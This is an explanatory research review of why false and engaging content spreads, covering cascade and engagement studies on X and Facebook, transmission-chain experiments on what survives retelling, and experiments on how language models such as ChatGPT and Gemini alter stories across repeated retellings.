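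False stories still reach more people than true ones in the reanalysis. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but true and false stories that reach that many spread in much the same pattern. A platform that flagged long chains of shares or demoted accounts with many followers would therefore slow both kinds of story equally. Ugander prefers measures that make people less likely to pass on falsehoods.

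True and false cascades may still differ in shape after they are matched for size. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets and found that, with cascade size held fixed, falsehood still predicted more retweets, especially deep in a cascade. But data on depth are weaker than data on size, because X credits every reshare to the original poster and researchers have to infer who got the story from whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with cascade size.

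Size is the relevant measure for selection because it is close to fitness. Matching true and false stories on size removes the difference that the selection term measures. Matching is a good way to study how stories spread, but it cannot show which kind spreads more.

### Per post, per follower and in total

For *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook* (2021), Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues collected 7.5 million posts that 2,551 American news publishers made on Facebook between August 2020 and January 2021. They used two rating services to classify 236 of the publishers as sources of misinformation. How these publishers compare with the rest depends on the denominator used to measure engagement. The table compares their figures with those for X from Li and Gao, whose work on the 2024 election supplied much of the evidence about X's score.

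| Comparison | Low-credibility sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: total engagement | 2.0 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Facebook: average engagement per post | 4,670 | 765 |
| Facebook: engagement per follower, average page | 3.71 | 3.15 |
| Facebook: engagement per follower, median page | 1.46 | 2.06 |
| X: average impressions per original post, relative to high-credibility sources | 0.33 | 1 |
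| X: replies, retweets and quotes per post, at equal total engagement | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The Facebook pages with a reputation for misinformation made about 6% of the posts and drew about 27% of the engagement. If engagement measures fitness, the selection term is about +21 percentage points.

Part of that advantage came from large audiences. On the far left, the median misinformation page had 1.1 million followers, compared with 248,000 for other far-left pages. Edelson and colleagues also divided each page's engagement by its followers. By that measure, the typical misinformation page got less engagement than the typical non-misinformation page, but a few got so much that they raised the misinformation average above that level. Misinformation pages got more engagement per follower than other pages on the far right, but less in the political centre. In an interview published by GPB, a public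 broadcaster in Georgia, Edelson put the advantage on the far right at almost double.

According to the same interview, Facebook replied that engagement is not the same as the number of people who see a post. The objection is fair, because Edelson and colleagues had no data on impressions, though they did have view counts for videos. In every political group except the slightly left-leaning one, which had few videos from misinformation pages, the median video from a misinformation page got more views than the median video from other pages. View counts are also an imperfect measure of attention, because 283 videos had more reactions, comments and shares than views.

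Li and Gao had impression counts for 18,884 original posts that linked to a source of known credibility. On average, posts linking to low-credibility sources got a third as many impressions as posts linking to mainstream ones (95% interval for the ratio 0.22 to 0.51). Their figures imply that low-credibility posts made up about 44% of the sample, but these posts received only 20.6% of the impressions. The selection term, which is the share of impressions minus the share of posts, is therefore about −23 points, nearly the reverse of the result for Facebook.

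Both results can be right. Edelson and colleagues counted posts on publishers' own pages, while Li and Gao counted posts by anyone who linked to a publisher, from national newspapers to people with a handful of followers. A post's reach is roughly its author's following multiplied by the fraction of followers who see it, plus any non-followers the recommender shows it to. Suppose a mainstream outlet has a million followers and its typical post reaches 3% of them, or 30,000 people, while an unreliable account has 200,000 followers and reaches 5%, or 10,000. The unreliable account reaches a larger share of its followers, but its typical post reaches only a third as many people.

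Ranking can also increase the reach of low-credibility posts without putting them ahead of credible ones. Li and Gao cite recent audits of X that document amplification of such content. Amplification compares a post's reach in one feed with its reach in another, so a post can gain from ranking and still reach fewer people than a newspaper's post.

The best comparison for measuring selection depends on who is imitating. People who copy whatever they happen to see are influenced by raw reach, which favoured mainstream sources on X. Producers who learn from their own view counts compare their own posts with one another, so the size of the *New York Times*' following is irrelevant. When posts are grouped by account, the covariance of falsity with reach can have opposite signs between accounts and within them. If large accounts mostly post accurate material, the between-account part is negative,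 even if each account would gain followers by posting something false.

### Outrage and novelty

*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing posts from the same accounts. It covers over a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and 2020–21. In one of the Twitter studies, the researchers identified users who had posted links to low-credibility sources, then collected the same users' links to trustworthy sources. The odds that a reply contained moral outrage were 57% higher for the low-credibility links. Posts that provoked outrage were also shared more, whichever kind of source they linked to. On Twitter, the association between outrage and sharing was stronger for low-credibility sources in two of the studies and stronger for trustworthy ones in another.

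They then ran an experiment to separate outrage from falsehood. They showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false, chosen to provoke either a lot of outrage or little. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, but about equally willing to share true and false ones. A second group of 745 people rated the accuracy of headlines. On average they could tell true from false, and outrage did not significantly change how well they could. People may therefore share an outrageous false headline without believing it.

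This suggests that people select for outrage rather than falsehood. Falsehood spreads with outrage because false stories provoke more of it, just as deception spread with surprise in the earlier example of 100 posts. But the experiment measured only what people said they would share. McLoughlin and colleagues also chose headlines for their level of outrage, which removed much of the difference in outrage between true and false stories that exists outside the laboratory.

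On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions also had more shares from people who had not opened them. This pattern was somewhat stronger for links from low-credibility sources. Other emotional reactions showed similar effects.

Novelty may work in the same way. Vosoughi and colleagues took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and compared the rumours with a sample of the tweets those users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim that novelty causes people to retweet.

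### Is falsehood freer to be attractive?

False stories are more novel and more outrageous than true ones, possibly because people who invent news have more stories to choose from than reporters do. A fabricator can use any story a reporter could, as well as anything that didn't happen, so the fabricator's best option must be at least as attractive to audiences as the reporter's. This assumes that producers know what audiences like, but audiences don't have to like falsehood itself. Fabricators are still limited, because a story has to be plausible enough to be believed and people who share falsehoods risk their reputations.

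Acerbi counters that reliable outlets seek the same reactions. They can provoke these reactions without inventing anything, because on most days something shocking has happened somewhere and editors can lead with it. Acerbi lists strong emotion, surprise, humour, provocation and novelty as features that help almost any content spread. If reliable outlets already choose stories for these features, a fabricator has less to gain by inventing stories that have them.

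Research on negative news supports part of this reply. Soroka and McAdams (2015), in *News, Politics, and Negativity*, measured viewers' physical reactions to real news stories and found that negative stories produced stronger and longer-lasting responses. Soroka and Wlezien (2026), in *Negativity and Misinformation*, argue that a preference for bad news accounts for a substantial part of the inaccuracy in ordinary coverage. They use unemployment as their example, comparing over 20 years of transcripts from six major American broadcasters with the official figures.

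This could mislead people without a single false sentence. Suppose unemployment rises in ten months and falls in ten, and a broadcaster covers eight of the rises and two of the falls. Each report is correct, but regular viewers will probably believe that things are getting worse. By the definition used here, the coverage as a whole is deceptive, although every study above would count the broadcaster as reliable. *Misinformation perceived as a bigger informational threat than negativity*, a survey in several countries, suggests that negativity may be the more widespread problem, even though respondents worry more about misinformation.

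Negative language does not reliably attract attention. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analysed more than 150,000 randomised tests of headlines on 398 news platforms and found that negative language had no effect on average. It helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and follow-up experiments suggested that the effect depends on what readers want. Producers who know their audience well should therefore benefit most from being free to invent content.

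Acerbi seems right that reliable and unreliable outlets probably differ less than the argument from freedom suggests. But that doesn't mean selection for attention is harmless when reliable outlets compete. If they compete by choosing unrepresentative facts, comparisons of reliable and unreliable sources will miss some of the deception that selection produces.

### How much false content is there?

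Another objection is that false content is too rare to matter, however well it spreads. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that 10% of tweets linking to news outlets in the five months before the vote led to fake news, and another 15% to extremely biased news. Adjusting for how often users tweeted lowered the combined share from 25% to 12%, so very active accounts had posted much of this content. In France, *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found only 4,888 links to known fake stories in 60 million political tweets, about one in 12,000, though the count relied on a newspaper's list of fake stories that may have missed many. TRAILS's *Misinformation on Facebook Got Six Times More Clicks Than Factual News* mentions other research that, like Acerbi's review, found that misinformation circulated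 mainly among a small number of motivated partisans.

These shares depend heavily on the denominator. In Li and Gao's data, links to low-credibility sources appeared in 0.82% of all posts about the 2024 election but in about 37% of posts with a clear credibility label.

A small share is also weak evidence of whether that share is rising or falling. If deceptive posts produced 1.5 imitations for every one that accurate posts produced, and each copy was as deceptive or accurate as its original, a deceptive share of 1% would pass 50% in the twelfth generation. But false stories have circulated on social media for far more than twelve rounds of imitation without becoming the majority. Either their average advantage must be much smaller, or something else must limit their spread, such as moderation or a limited number of people willing to share them.

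The stronger answer to the objection is that these studies classify a post by the website it links to, so they cannot label a post without a link, whatever it claims. Only 9.9% of the posts in Li and Gao's data contained a link. If 1% of the posts without links were deceptive, they would outnumber all the posts that linked to low-credibility sources.

Images are the most obvious gap in studies that rely on links, which would miss pictures, real or generated, uploaded directly to X. On Facebook, photo posts produced 73.5% of the engagement with far-left misinformation pages, compared with 17.6% for other far-left pages. Edelson and colleagues could count those photos because they had classified pages rather than links.

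We can infer little about synthetic content made for money from the small number of people who share political falsehoods, because a generated picture of a flood doesn't need partisans to pass it on. Acerbi expects producers who earn money from their posts to follow engagement figures more closely than other users and to adapt faster, which could make them far more visible than their small numbers would lead us to expect.

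## Which stories survive when people retell them, and which when they only share them?

It is hard to tell whether a widely circulated false story was attractive from the start or became so as people retold it. Laboratory experiments can distinguish the two because researchers choose the original story and keep every later version.

### How a transmission chain works

Researchers usually study retelling with transmission chains, a method that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered and described in 1932. One person reads a text and reproduces it from memory for a second person, who reproduces that version for a third, and so on. Bartlett gave British participants a Native American story, and they gradually changed it to fit their own culture as they retold it. Researchers now start many chains from the same text so they can tell regular changes from one participant's quirks. Most chains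 have between three and ten people. Researchers score each version by counting how many pieces of information from the original it still contains.

In a chain of retellings, each version of a story has exactly one successor, so the details compete rather than whole versions, and people forget some details sooner than others. Suppose each reteller keeps a frightening detail with probability 0.9 and a reassuring one with probability 0.8. The difference is small after one retelling, but after ten the frightening detail survives in 35% of chains and the reassuring one in 11%.

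Longer chains of retelling can reverse the result of a single memory test. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of research methods, describes an experiment by Yoshihisa Kashima with a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. The first two people in each chain readily reproduced the contradictory details, but the stereotypical details survived better over whole chains.

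Critics object that each participant in a chain hears the story from only one source, whereas people outside the laboratory usually hear about something from several. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, 2024) accept this but reply that an experiment, like a model, is useful because it leaves things out. For the study of feeds, a more serious omission is that participants have to pass the story on.

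### Gossip, bad news and risk

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, compared gossip with material about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. They defined gossip as information about intense relationships between other people. Participants passed on more of the gossip, and more accurately. In a second experiment, the researchers made the texts equally coherent and got the same result. They also included everyday social encounters with nothing scandalous in them, which survived just as well as the gossip. Social information in general therefore seems to have the advantage, so a producer of synthetic content could use it without inventing a scandal.

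Bad news also survives retelling well. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story containing positive, negative and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people. The negative events survived better than the positive ones, and the ambiguous events became more negative with each retelling. The second result matters more for deception. For example, if a story mentions that a man took a bag from a parked car and a later version says he stole it, readers will believe in a crime that the original never reported, although nobody in the chain meant to mislead them.

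Bebbington and colleagues had expected anxious people to pass on more bad news, but showing participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety made no difference. In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the paper, Piers Kelly wondered whether the results would change if participants believed the story was true. He argued that people will tolerate a dull story if it is true, but that fiction needs problems to be interesting. Thomas Müller noted that more of the ambiguous events became positive or negative than stayed ambiguous. Retelling may therefore favour unambiguous stories as well as negative ones.

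Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) replaced written retelling with conversation in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles for and against it, then discussed it for as long as they liked with the second person, who then talked to the third, and so on.

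Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information, 13 of which came up again in the second. Only three reached the end, all of them distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. Information about side effects disappeared at about the same rate as personal anecdotes.

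The tone of the conversations lasted longer than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves to the number of positive and negative statements at each position x in the chain. Positive statements declined as x^−0.96 and negative ones as x^−0.62, so by the tenth position about 11% of the positive statements remained, compared with about 24% of the negative ones.

Some of that difference may come from what the participants already thought. On a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), their average initial rating of chemicals in food and cosmetics was about 0.65. Those who considered triclosan more dangerous also tended to filter out more of the positive statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved towards what they had heard, by an amount that Moussaïd and colleagues describe with a simple rule:

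new opinion = old opinion + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old opinion)

A listener who starts at 0.65 and hears a message that is 90% negative moves 45% of the way towards the message, to 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.76, and will probably give the next person a gloomier account. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated long chains of like-minded people, the message ended up matching the group's original view, even if it had first supported the opposite one. This audience started out worried about chemicals, and a relaxed group would have made the message more reassuring. Retelling may therefore favour whatever the audience already believes.

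Jagiello and Hills (2018) followed up this work by comparing topics that people dread to different degrees. Messages became more negative along the chains, especially for the high-dread topic. Giving participants the original balanced information again did not remove the bias, which suggests that republishing the facts may not be enough to correct a rumour.

Good news can also do well when people retell it. *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) describes another chain experiment, in which moral content had no advantage in general, but morally good content did better than content that was only arousing.

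### Attention, memory and the choice to pass on

Participants in a chain have to read the story and repeat it, so the method mostly tests memory. In ordinary life people also choose what to read and what to pass on. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews the evidence on attention, memory and the choice to pass something on, and finds that a bias in one need not appear in the others.

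Emotional material attracts attention, especially threatening or disgusting images. That doesn't always mean people want more of it, since noticing a threat quickly also helps them look away. People are more likely to remember emotional and social information, as well as stories with one or two supernatural elements, such as a ghost that walks through walls.

The evidence on what people choose to pass on is much less consistent, partly because it depends on who is listening. In one experiment that Stubbersfield reviews, people favoured negative information when they had no audience, but not when they had one. In another, they preferred to tell positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. Americans were more willing to share disgusting stories than milder ones, while an Indian sample preferred stories that evoked happiness or surprise. People who pass on a story are also managing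 what others think of them.

Experiments on whether people choose to pass on threats have produced conflicting results. Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer ran chains in which participants selected items to share with the next person, so they didn't have to remember them. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, participants preferred to share and hear information about danger over other negative information, even when the danger was extremely unlikely. But Stubbersfield cites another study in which threats did worse than positive stories.

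Stubbersfield suggests that biases towards threats and bad news may mainly affect what people notice and remember, while biases towards positive or stereotypical content may mainly affect what they choose to pass on. He calls this a hypothesis, because researchers have studied memory far more than sharing. If he is right, electronic media should weaken the biases that depend on memory, since people can forward a message without remembering it.

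### Rewriting a story to make it interesting

Many producers have a story's text in front of them and rework it to attract an audience, rather than retelling it from memory or forwarding it unchanged. *Faking the News* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2018) describes a transmission chain at Durham University that comes close to this situation.

The researchers took four stories from the BBC News website. Two were rather dull, one about a plan to plant trees on a Cumbrian fell to help black grouse and the other about traffic delays caused by two lorries with abnormal loads on a bridge at Inverness. The other two were about a pea plant growing in a man's lung and a police sniper who sedated a tiger in a Harlem apartment. Eleven students rated the originals from 1 to 7 on emotion, plausibility, relevance, survival information, social information and gender stereotypes.

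Thirty other participants then formed ten chains of three. The researchers told them to make each story "as interesting as possible", so that a reader would be likely to tell it to a friend. They could change anything but had to make at least two changes. Each person worked from the previous person's text and didn't need to remember it. The chains produced 40 final stories, which 100 new participants rated, with ten people rating each story. The table gives average ratings before and after the rewriting, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

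| Story | Plausibility | Emotion | Social information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on a fell | 6.00 → 2.77* | 3.73 → 4.18 | 1.82 → 2.51 |
| Lorries on a bridge | 4.91 → 2.89* | 3.36 → 4.21 | 2.36 → 3.56* |
| Pea plant in a lung | 2.82 → 1.94 | 5.55 → 4.76 | 2.91 → 2.66 |
| Tiger in an apartment | 3.82 → 2.20* | 5.36 → 4.54* | 2.45 → 2.77 |

Stubbersfield and colleagues conclude that rewriting adds some of the content people favour to stories that start with little of it, but not to stories that already have plenty. The evidence for such gains is thin, because only the bridge story gained, and only in social information. With four stories and six ratings, about one of the 24 comparisons would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The fall in plausibility is much more convincing, because it was significant in three stories and the fourth was barely plausible to begin with.

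The edits show what participants thought would be interesting. More than half of the final stories contained jokes, and more than half exaggerated something. One version enlarged the growth in the man's lung from half an inch to three miles. Participants added an impossible element, such as a unicorn or a superhero, to just over half of the stories, and a reference to popular culture, such as the actor Charlie Sheen, to 30%. Neither dull story became significantly more emotional for readers, and the tiger story became less emotional.

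Of the human experiments described here, this is the closest to a producer rewriting for engagement. The participants had a source text, an audience to please and complete freedom to invent, and nobody asked them to be accurate. A producer who asks a generator to make a news report more shareable gives it much the same task.

Participants in the experiment had no reason to keep their stories believable. A story about a three-mile pea plant is false but will deceive almost nobody, whereas a producer who wants people to take the story seriously would stop at three inches. The experiment shows that people readily give up accuracy when someone asks them to be interesting, but not that they produce convincing falsehoods.

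The experiment also differed from a platform in that every version went on to the next person, including the bad ones, and participants never learned which edits had worked. On a platform, most of the failed jokes would disappear and producers would imitate the few that did well. Stubbersfield and colleagues similarly suggest that improving a good story is difficult and that readers would normally pick out the most successful versions. The averages in the table are therefore a poor guide to the best of the ten versions, which a ranked feed would be likely to promote.

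### The same stories, retold and shared

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) tested memory and sharing with the same material so that the two could be compared. He ran two preregistered experiments, publishing the plan in advance. He wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In the disgust story, an infectious disease breaks out in a fictional American hospital. One version blames contaminated faeces in the toilets, while the neutral version says the disease can spread when people touch each other. Of the other two stories, one had a version with a negative detail and the other had a version with a threatening detail.

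In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain formed 360 chains of three, 60 for each version of each story. Each person read the text and then, on a new screen, rewrote it as if retelling it to a friend. Acerbi scored each retelling against a list of nine to eleven pieces of information. In the second experiment, 1,200 other people read one version of each story and said whether they would share it. Half imagined sharing it anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and the other half imagined sharing it with friends on their favourite social media.

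The table compares each version with its neutral counterpart. The odds ratios, calculated from Acerbi's coefficients, show how much the special detail changed the odds of sharing. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Special detail | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More survived | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Threatening | More survived | 1.26 (not significant) | 1.18 (not significant) |
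| Disgusting | No significant difference | 0.69 | 0.94 (not significant) |

Negative content did better in both the retelling and sharing experiments, while threatening content did better only in retelling. Disgusting content had no advantage in either, and people were less willing to share it anonymously than the neutral version. Acerbi suggests that content biases may be weaker in online sharing than in storytelling, which would help explain why fake news spreads less than we would expect from its attractive content.

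The result for negative content is the most reliable. Acerbi ran each experiment twice and pooled the data, and the negative story kept its advantage when he changed the scoring. The contrast between threat and disgust is much less reliable. In the main analysis he counted how much of the whole story survived, on the theory that one gripping detail helps people remember the rest. When he counted only the detail that differed, disgust had an advantage in retelling but threat did not.

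The sharing experiment doesn't rule out an advantage for threats either. Judging by the coefficient and its p-value, the true odds ratio for anonymous sharing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.81. The experiment also used only one story for each kind of content, and the two versions of the negative story differed more in their ratings than the versions of the other stories did. Some of the apparent difference between negativity and threat may therefore come from the particular stories used.

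People said they would share only 27% of the stories anonymously and 18% with friends. Acerbi thinks the stories may have lacked personal relevance, and that people worry more about their reputation among friends. The question was hypothetical, but he cites evidence that such answers predict real sharing fairly well.

Results from retelling chains therefore need adjusting before they are applied to a share button. Suppose 10% of readers want to pass on a threatening story and 15% want to pass on a funny one. If they have to retell it, 60% of the willing readers remember the threatening story well enough, but only 30% remember the funny one. So 6% of readers pass on the threatening story and 4.5% pass on the funny one. With a share button, readers don't have to remember the story, so more of them pass on the funny one (15%) than the threatening one (10%).

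Stories that involve threat or disgust could still gain reach on a feed that ranks by watch time, even if people are no more likely to share them, because they hold attention. Acerbi's second experiment could not detect this, because its participants saw every story and answered questions only about sharing.

### Inferring a bias from retweets

Data on real retweets avoid the problem of hypothetical questions, but the platform has already influenced what people see. Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets*, studied claims of large-scale fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. They used nearly 4 million tweets from a community of about 342,000 users who promoted these claims between October and December 2020.

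They first built a simulation in which users tweet and retweet over 216 steps of six hours each. The chance that a user picks a given tweet to retweet is proportional to

Fᵃ × Tᵈ × Mᶜ ÷ ageᵍ

- F is the number of retweets the tweet already has. The exponent a measures how much users follow the crowd.
- T is the author's follower count, and d is its influence.
- M is the attractiveness of the tweet's content, a random number that is usually near 1. The exponent c is the strength of content bias. If c is 0, content makes no difference.
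- The last term makes older tweets less likely to be retweeted, at a rate set by g.

Youngblood and colleagues could observe how many retweets each tweet received, but not the exponents, so they had to estimate them. They ran the simulation 500,000 times with different exponents and summarised each run in four numbers, including the share of tweets that appeared only once. They then trained a statistical model to estimate the exponents from those four numbers and applied it to the real data. This is a form of approximate Bayesian computation, which is useful when a process is easy to simulate but too complicated to solve directly.

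The best estimate for c was 4.6, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 5.7. At that value, a tweet with twice the average attractiveness is about 24 (2^4.6) times as likely to be retweeted as an average one. Follower counts and earlier retweets appeared to matter much less, though the estimates of both effects were very uncertain.

The simulation does not include what the tweets said, so a high c cannot show that users preferred negative ones. Youngblood and colleagues tested this separately by scoring each tweet's emotional tone with software and relating it to the number of retweets, controlling for the author, follower count, length and any picture or video. A tweet one standard deviation more negative got about 4% more retweets, according to the ratio in their results table, though their text gives 5.7%. A picture or video was associated with 52% more retweets, and one standard deviation of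 extra length with 48% more.

The gap between 24 times and 4% is large. If the content bias is as strong as the simulation suggests, negative tone, at least as software measures it, explains very little of it. Something else about the tweets or their authors must explain most of it. The measure is also imperfect, because the software counts words such as "fraud" as negative, and almost everyone in these data was talking about fraud.

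The estimate of c also depends on what else the model includes. When Youngblood and colleagues left out both content and follower counts, the retweets looked like the result of random copying. When they included only content, the evidence for content bias disappeared. Different processes can produce nearly the same distribution of retweets, just as they can produce similar rising curves in Mesoudi's model.

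In the simulation, every user can retweet any tweet, but real users mostly chose from what Twitter's recommender showed them. No choice of exponents can correct for this difference. Suppose 1% of viewers retweet a tweet whatever its tone, and the recommender shows a neutral tweet to 10,000 people and a negative one to 10,400. The negative tweet gets 104 retweets and the neutral one 100, a 4% advantage, even though users had no preference for either.

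Youngblood and colleagues concede that Twitter's recommender confounds their estimates for followers and earlier retweets. They consider the result for negative emotion safer because Twitter's published code did not use the emotional tone of tweets. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a recommender that learns from past engagement can favour negative tweets without measuring their tone if it promotes authors or topics that happen to be negative. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side.

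If users did prefer negative tweets, the recommender could also have turned a small preference into a larger difference in retweets. To separate the two influences, Youngblood and colleagues propose that Twitter simulate users who retweet at random from timelines built by its real algorithm. Any advantage negative tweets had in that simulation would come from the ranking alone, and researchers could subtract it from the advantage among real users.

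## What changes when language models retell or choose content?

Producers can ask a language model, a generator that writes text, to retell a story. The model then replaces the people in the transmission chains, but it may keep different details than they did or change the tone. Some services also use language models to choose which posts people see, which affects selection rather than transformation.

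### Human-like biases in an early ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to summarise each story and make it shorter, leaving out information if necessary. They then gave it its own summary with the same request, and repeated this to make a chain of three summaries. They ran five chains for each experiment. They had preregistered the prediction that the model would favour the same details as people had, and it did in all five experiments. The table shows how much larger a share of the favoured details survived than of the other details, averaged over the chains.

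| Favoured details | Compared with | Example of a favoured detail | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit gender stereotypes | Contradict them | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | 5.8 |
| Negative | Positive | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | 11.7 |
| Social | Non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 32.1 |
| Threatening | Negative or neutral | A running shoe's straps can cause sprained ankles | 52.3 |
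| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Other details | Hairs from a man's chin turn into spiders | 7.6 |

The model also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, as people had. Unlike people, it kept gossip better than everyday social information. It made most of its changes in the first summary, so a producer who asks for a single summary gets nearly the full effect.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the human-written training text, which already contains the kinds of stories people prefer to pass on. Derex and colleagues further conclude that the biases seen in laboratory chains also operate in human culture at large. But the experiments used one model, one instruction and a few stories. The five chains in each experiment came out much alike, which shows that the model treated these stories consistently, but not that it would treat other stories the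 same way.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought that later models would probably keep most of these biases. Later studies, which mostly measured tone, suggest otherwise. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested news summaries from the browsers Edge, Chrome and Comet. When an article used clickbait or sensationalism, 86.6% of the summaries had neither, and only 0.2% of articles got a summary with more clickbait than the original.

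These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. A summary can be negative in its choice of events but neutral in tone if, for example, it includes a robbery and leaves out a charity concert, but describes the robbery in calm language.

### Where does a chain end up?

Three steps are too few to show where repeated retelling leads. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps to look for attractors, the forms towards which retellings drift. They used six language models and 20 human-written texts. In each chain, the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it.

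Software scored every version on four properties. Toxicity was the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1. Difficulty was roughly the years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters. For each combination of model, instruction and property, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the results of 100 chains:

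score after 50 steps = I + s × score at the start

The slope, s, measures how much of the original difference between texts survives. If s is 0, all texts end up with the same expected score, I, wherever they started. If s is between 0 and 1, the researchers can work out what would happen if the final text went through another 50 steps, and then another 50. The score stops changing when it reaches a value L for which L = I + sL, so

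L = I/(1 − s)

L is the attractor's position. The distance from L changes by a factor of s every 50 steps, so Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

Suppose the line for positivity has I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The attractor is then at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.6. A very negative text that starts at −0.9 would score −0.06 after 50 steps and 0.28 after 100. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 would fall to 0.66 and then 0.56.

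All the fitted lines had an attractor. To check the method, the researchers estimated attractor positions from the first ten steps and judged by eye that they agreed with the texts at step 50. However, a straight line can have only one attractor. With both Llama models, the final texts' positivity scores formed two separate clusters, so the estimated position may be a score that few of those texts had.

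Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell to nearly zero. Training models to suit human preferences seems to have strengthened those attractors. Changes in length varied by model, with GPT-3.5 shortening texts on average and GPT-4o-mini lengthening them.

The instruction had a large effect on attraction, which was weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. The two looser instructions also led to more positive texts. So when a producer asks for "something like this" instead of a paraphrase, the result will probably depend more on the model and less on the original.

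Language models' tendency to avoid toxicity works against the advantage outrage has in getting shared, but it does not make a text more accurate, because a polite text can still be false.

### What survives a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, looked more directly at what readers need to judge a claim. They passed texts through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash in turn, telling each to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Finally, they asked for a version for a human reader. They repeated the whole process 100 times for each text.

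The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 pieces of information survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the article shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived, but hedges and people's claims had a half-life of one step. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the plan argued that its budget was likely to increase. If a retelling drops "likely" or the councilman, readers may mistake one opponent's prediction for an established fact.

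The model made cautious texts more confident, but it made highly confident ones less so. In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners with the same facts but different levels of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts' confidence began between 2.4 and 7.2 and always ended near 4.4. Lowering confidence helps when a text overstates weak evidence, but the same shift toward the middle makes well-founded claims sound doubtful and lends support to claims that deserve doubt.

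Retelling removed much of the disagreement in the original texts. An article on data privacy presented three points of view, and on average fewer than one remained after retelling. When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, the more persuasive ones kept 25% of their key ideas and the less persuasive ones kept 14%. The gap was much smaller or absent when each argument was retold separately. Retellings preserved arguments for and against the policies about equally well.

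Some emotions survived retelling better than others. The researchers wrote five posts about changing jobs, each with a different dominant emotion. After 100 steps, anxiety was still dominant in 96% of the anxious posts and anger in 94% of the angry ones, but disgust in only 4% of the disgusted ones. The last step, which asked for a version for a human reader, changed the anxious posts more than the 100 retellings had. It reduced anxiety from 96% to 27% and anger from 94% to 59%, and most of the posts that changed became hopeful.

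The researchers then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and gave them either the originals or the final versions.

| Readers' responses | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the library plan answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Credibility of the cautious sweetener text (1 to 7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Credibility of the assertive sweetener text (1 to 7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
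| Fairness to both sides of a debate about a campus speaker (1 to 7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Genuineness of a highly emotional post (1 to 7) | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Readers of the library article noticed that they had less information, but readers of the sweetener texts found the retold versions more credible and were more willing to share them. Retelling could help deceptive content if it has the same effect on false claims, which the experiment did not test. Some of the gain probably came from how unconvincing the originals were, because few people would trust a text that calls a claim about sweeteners a mathematical fact.

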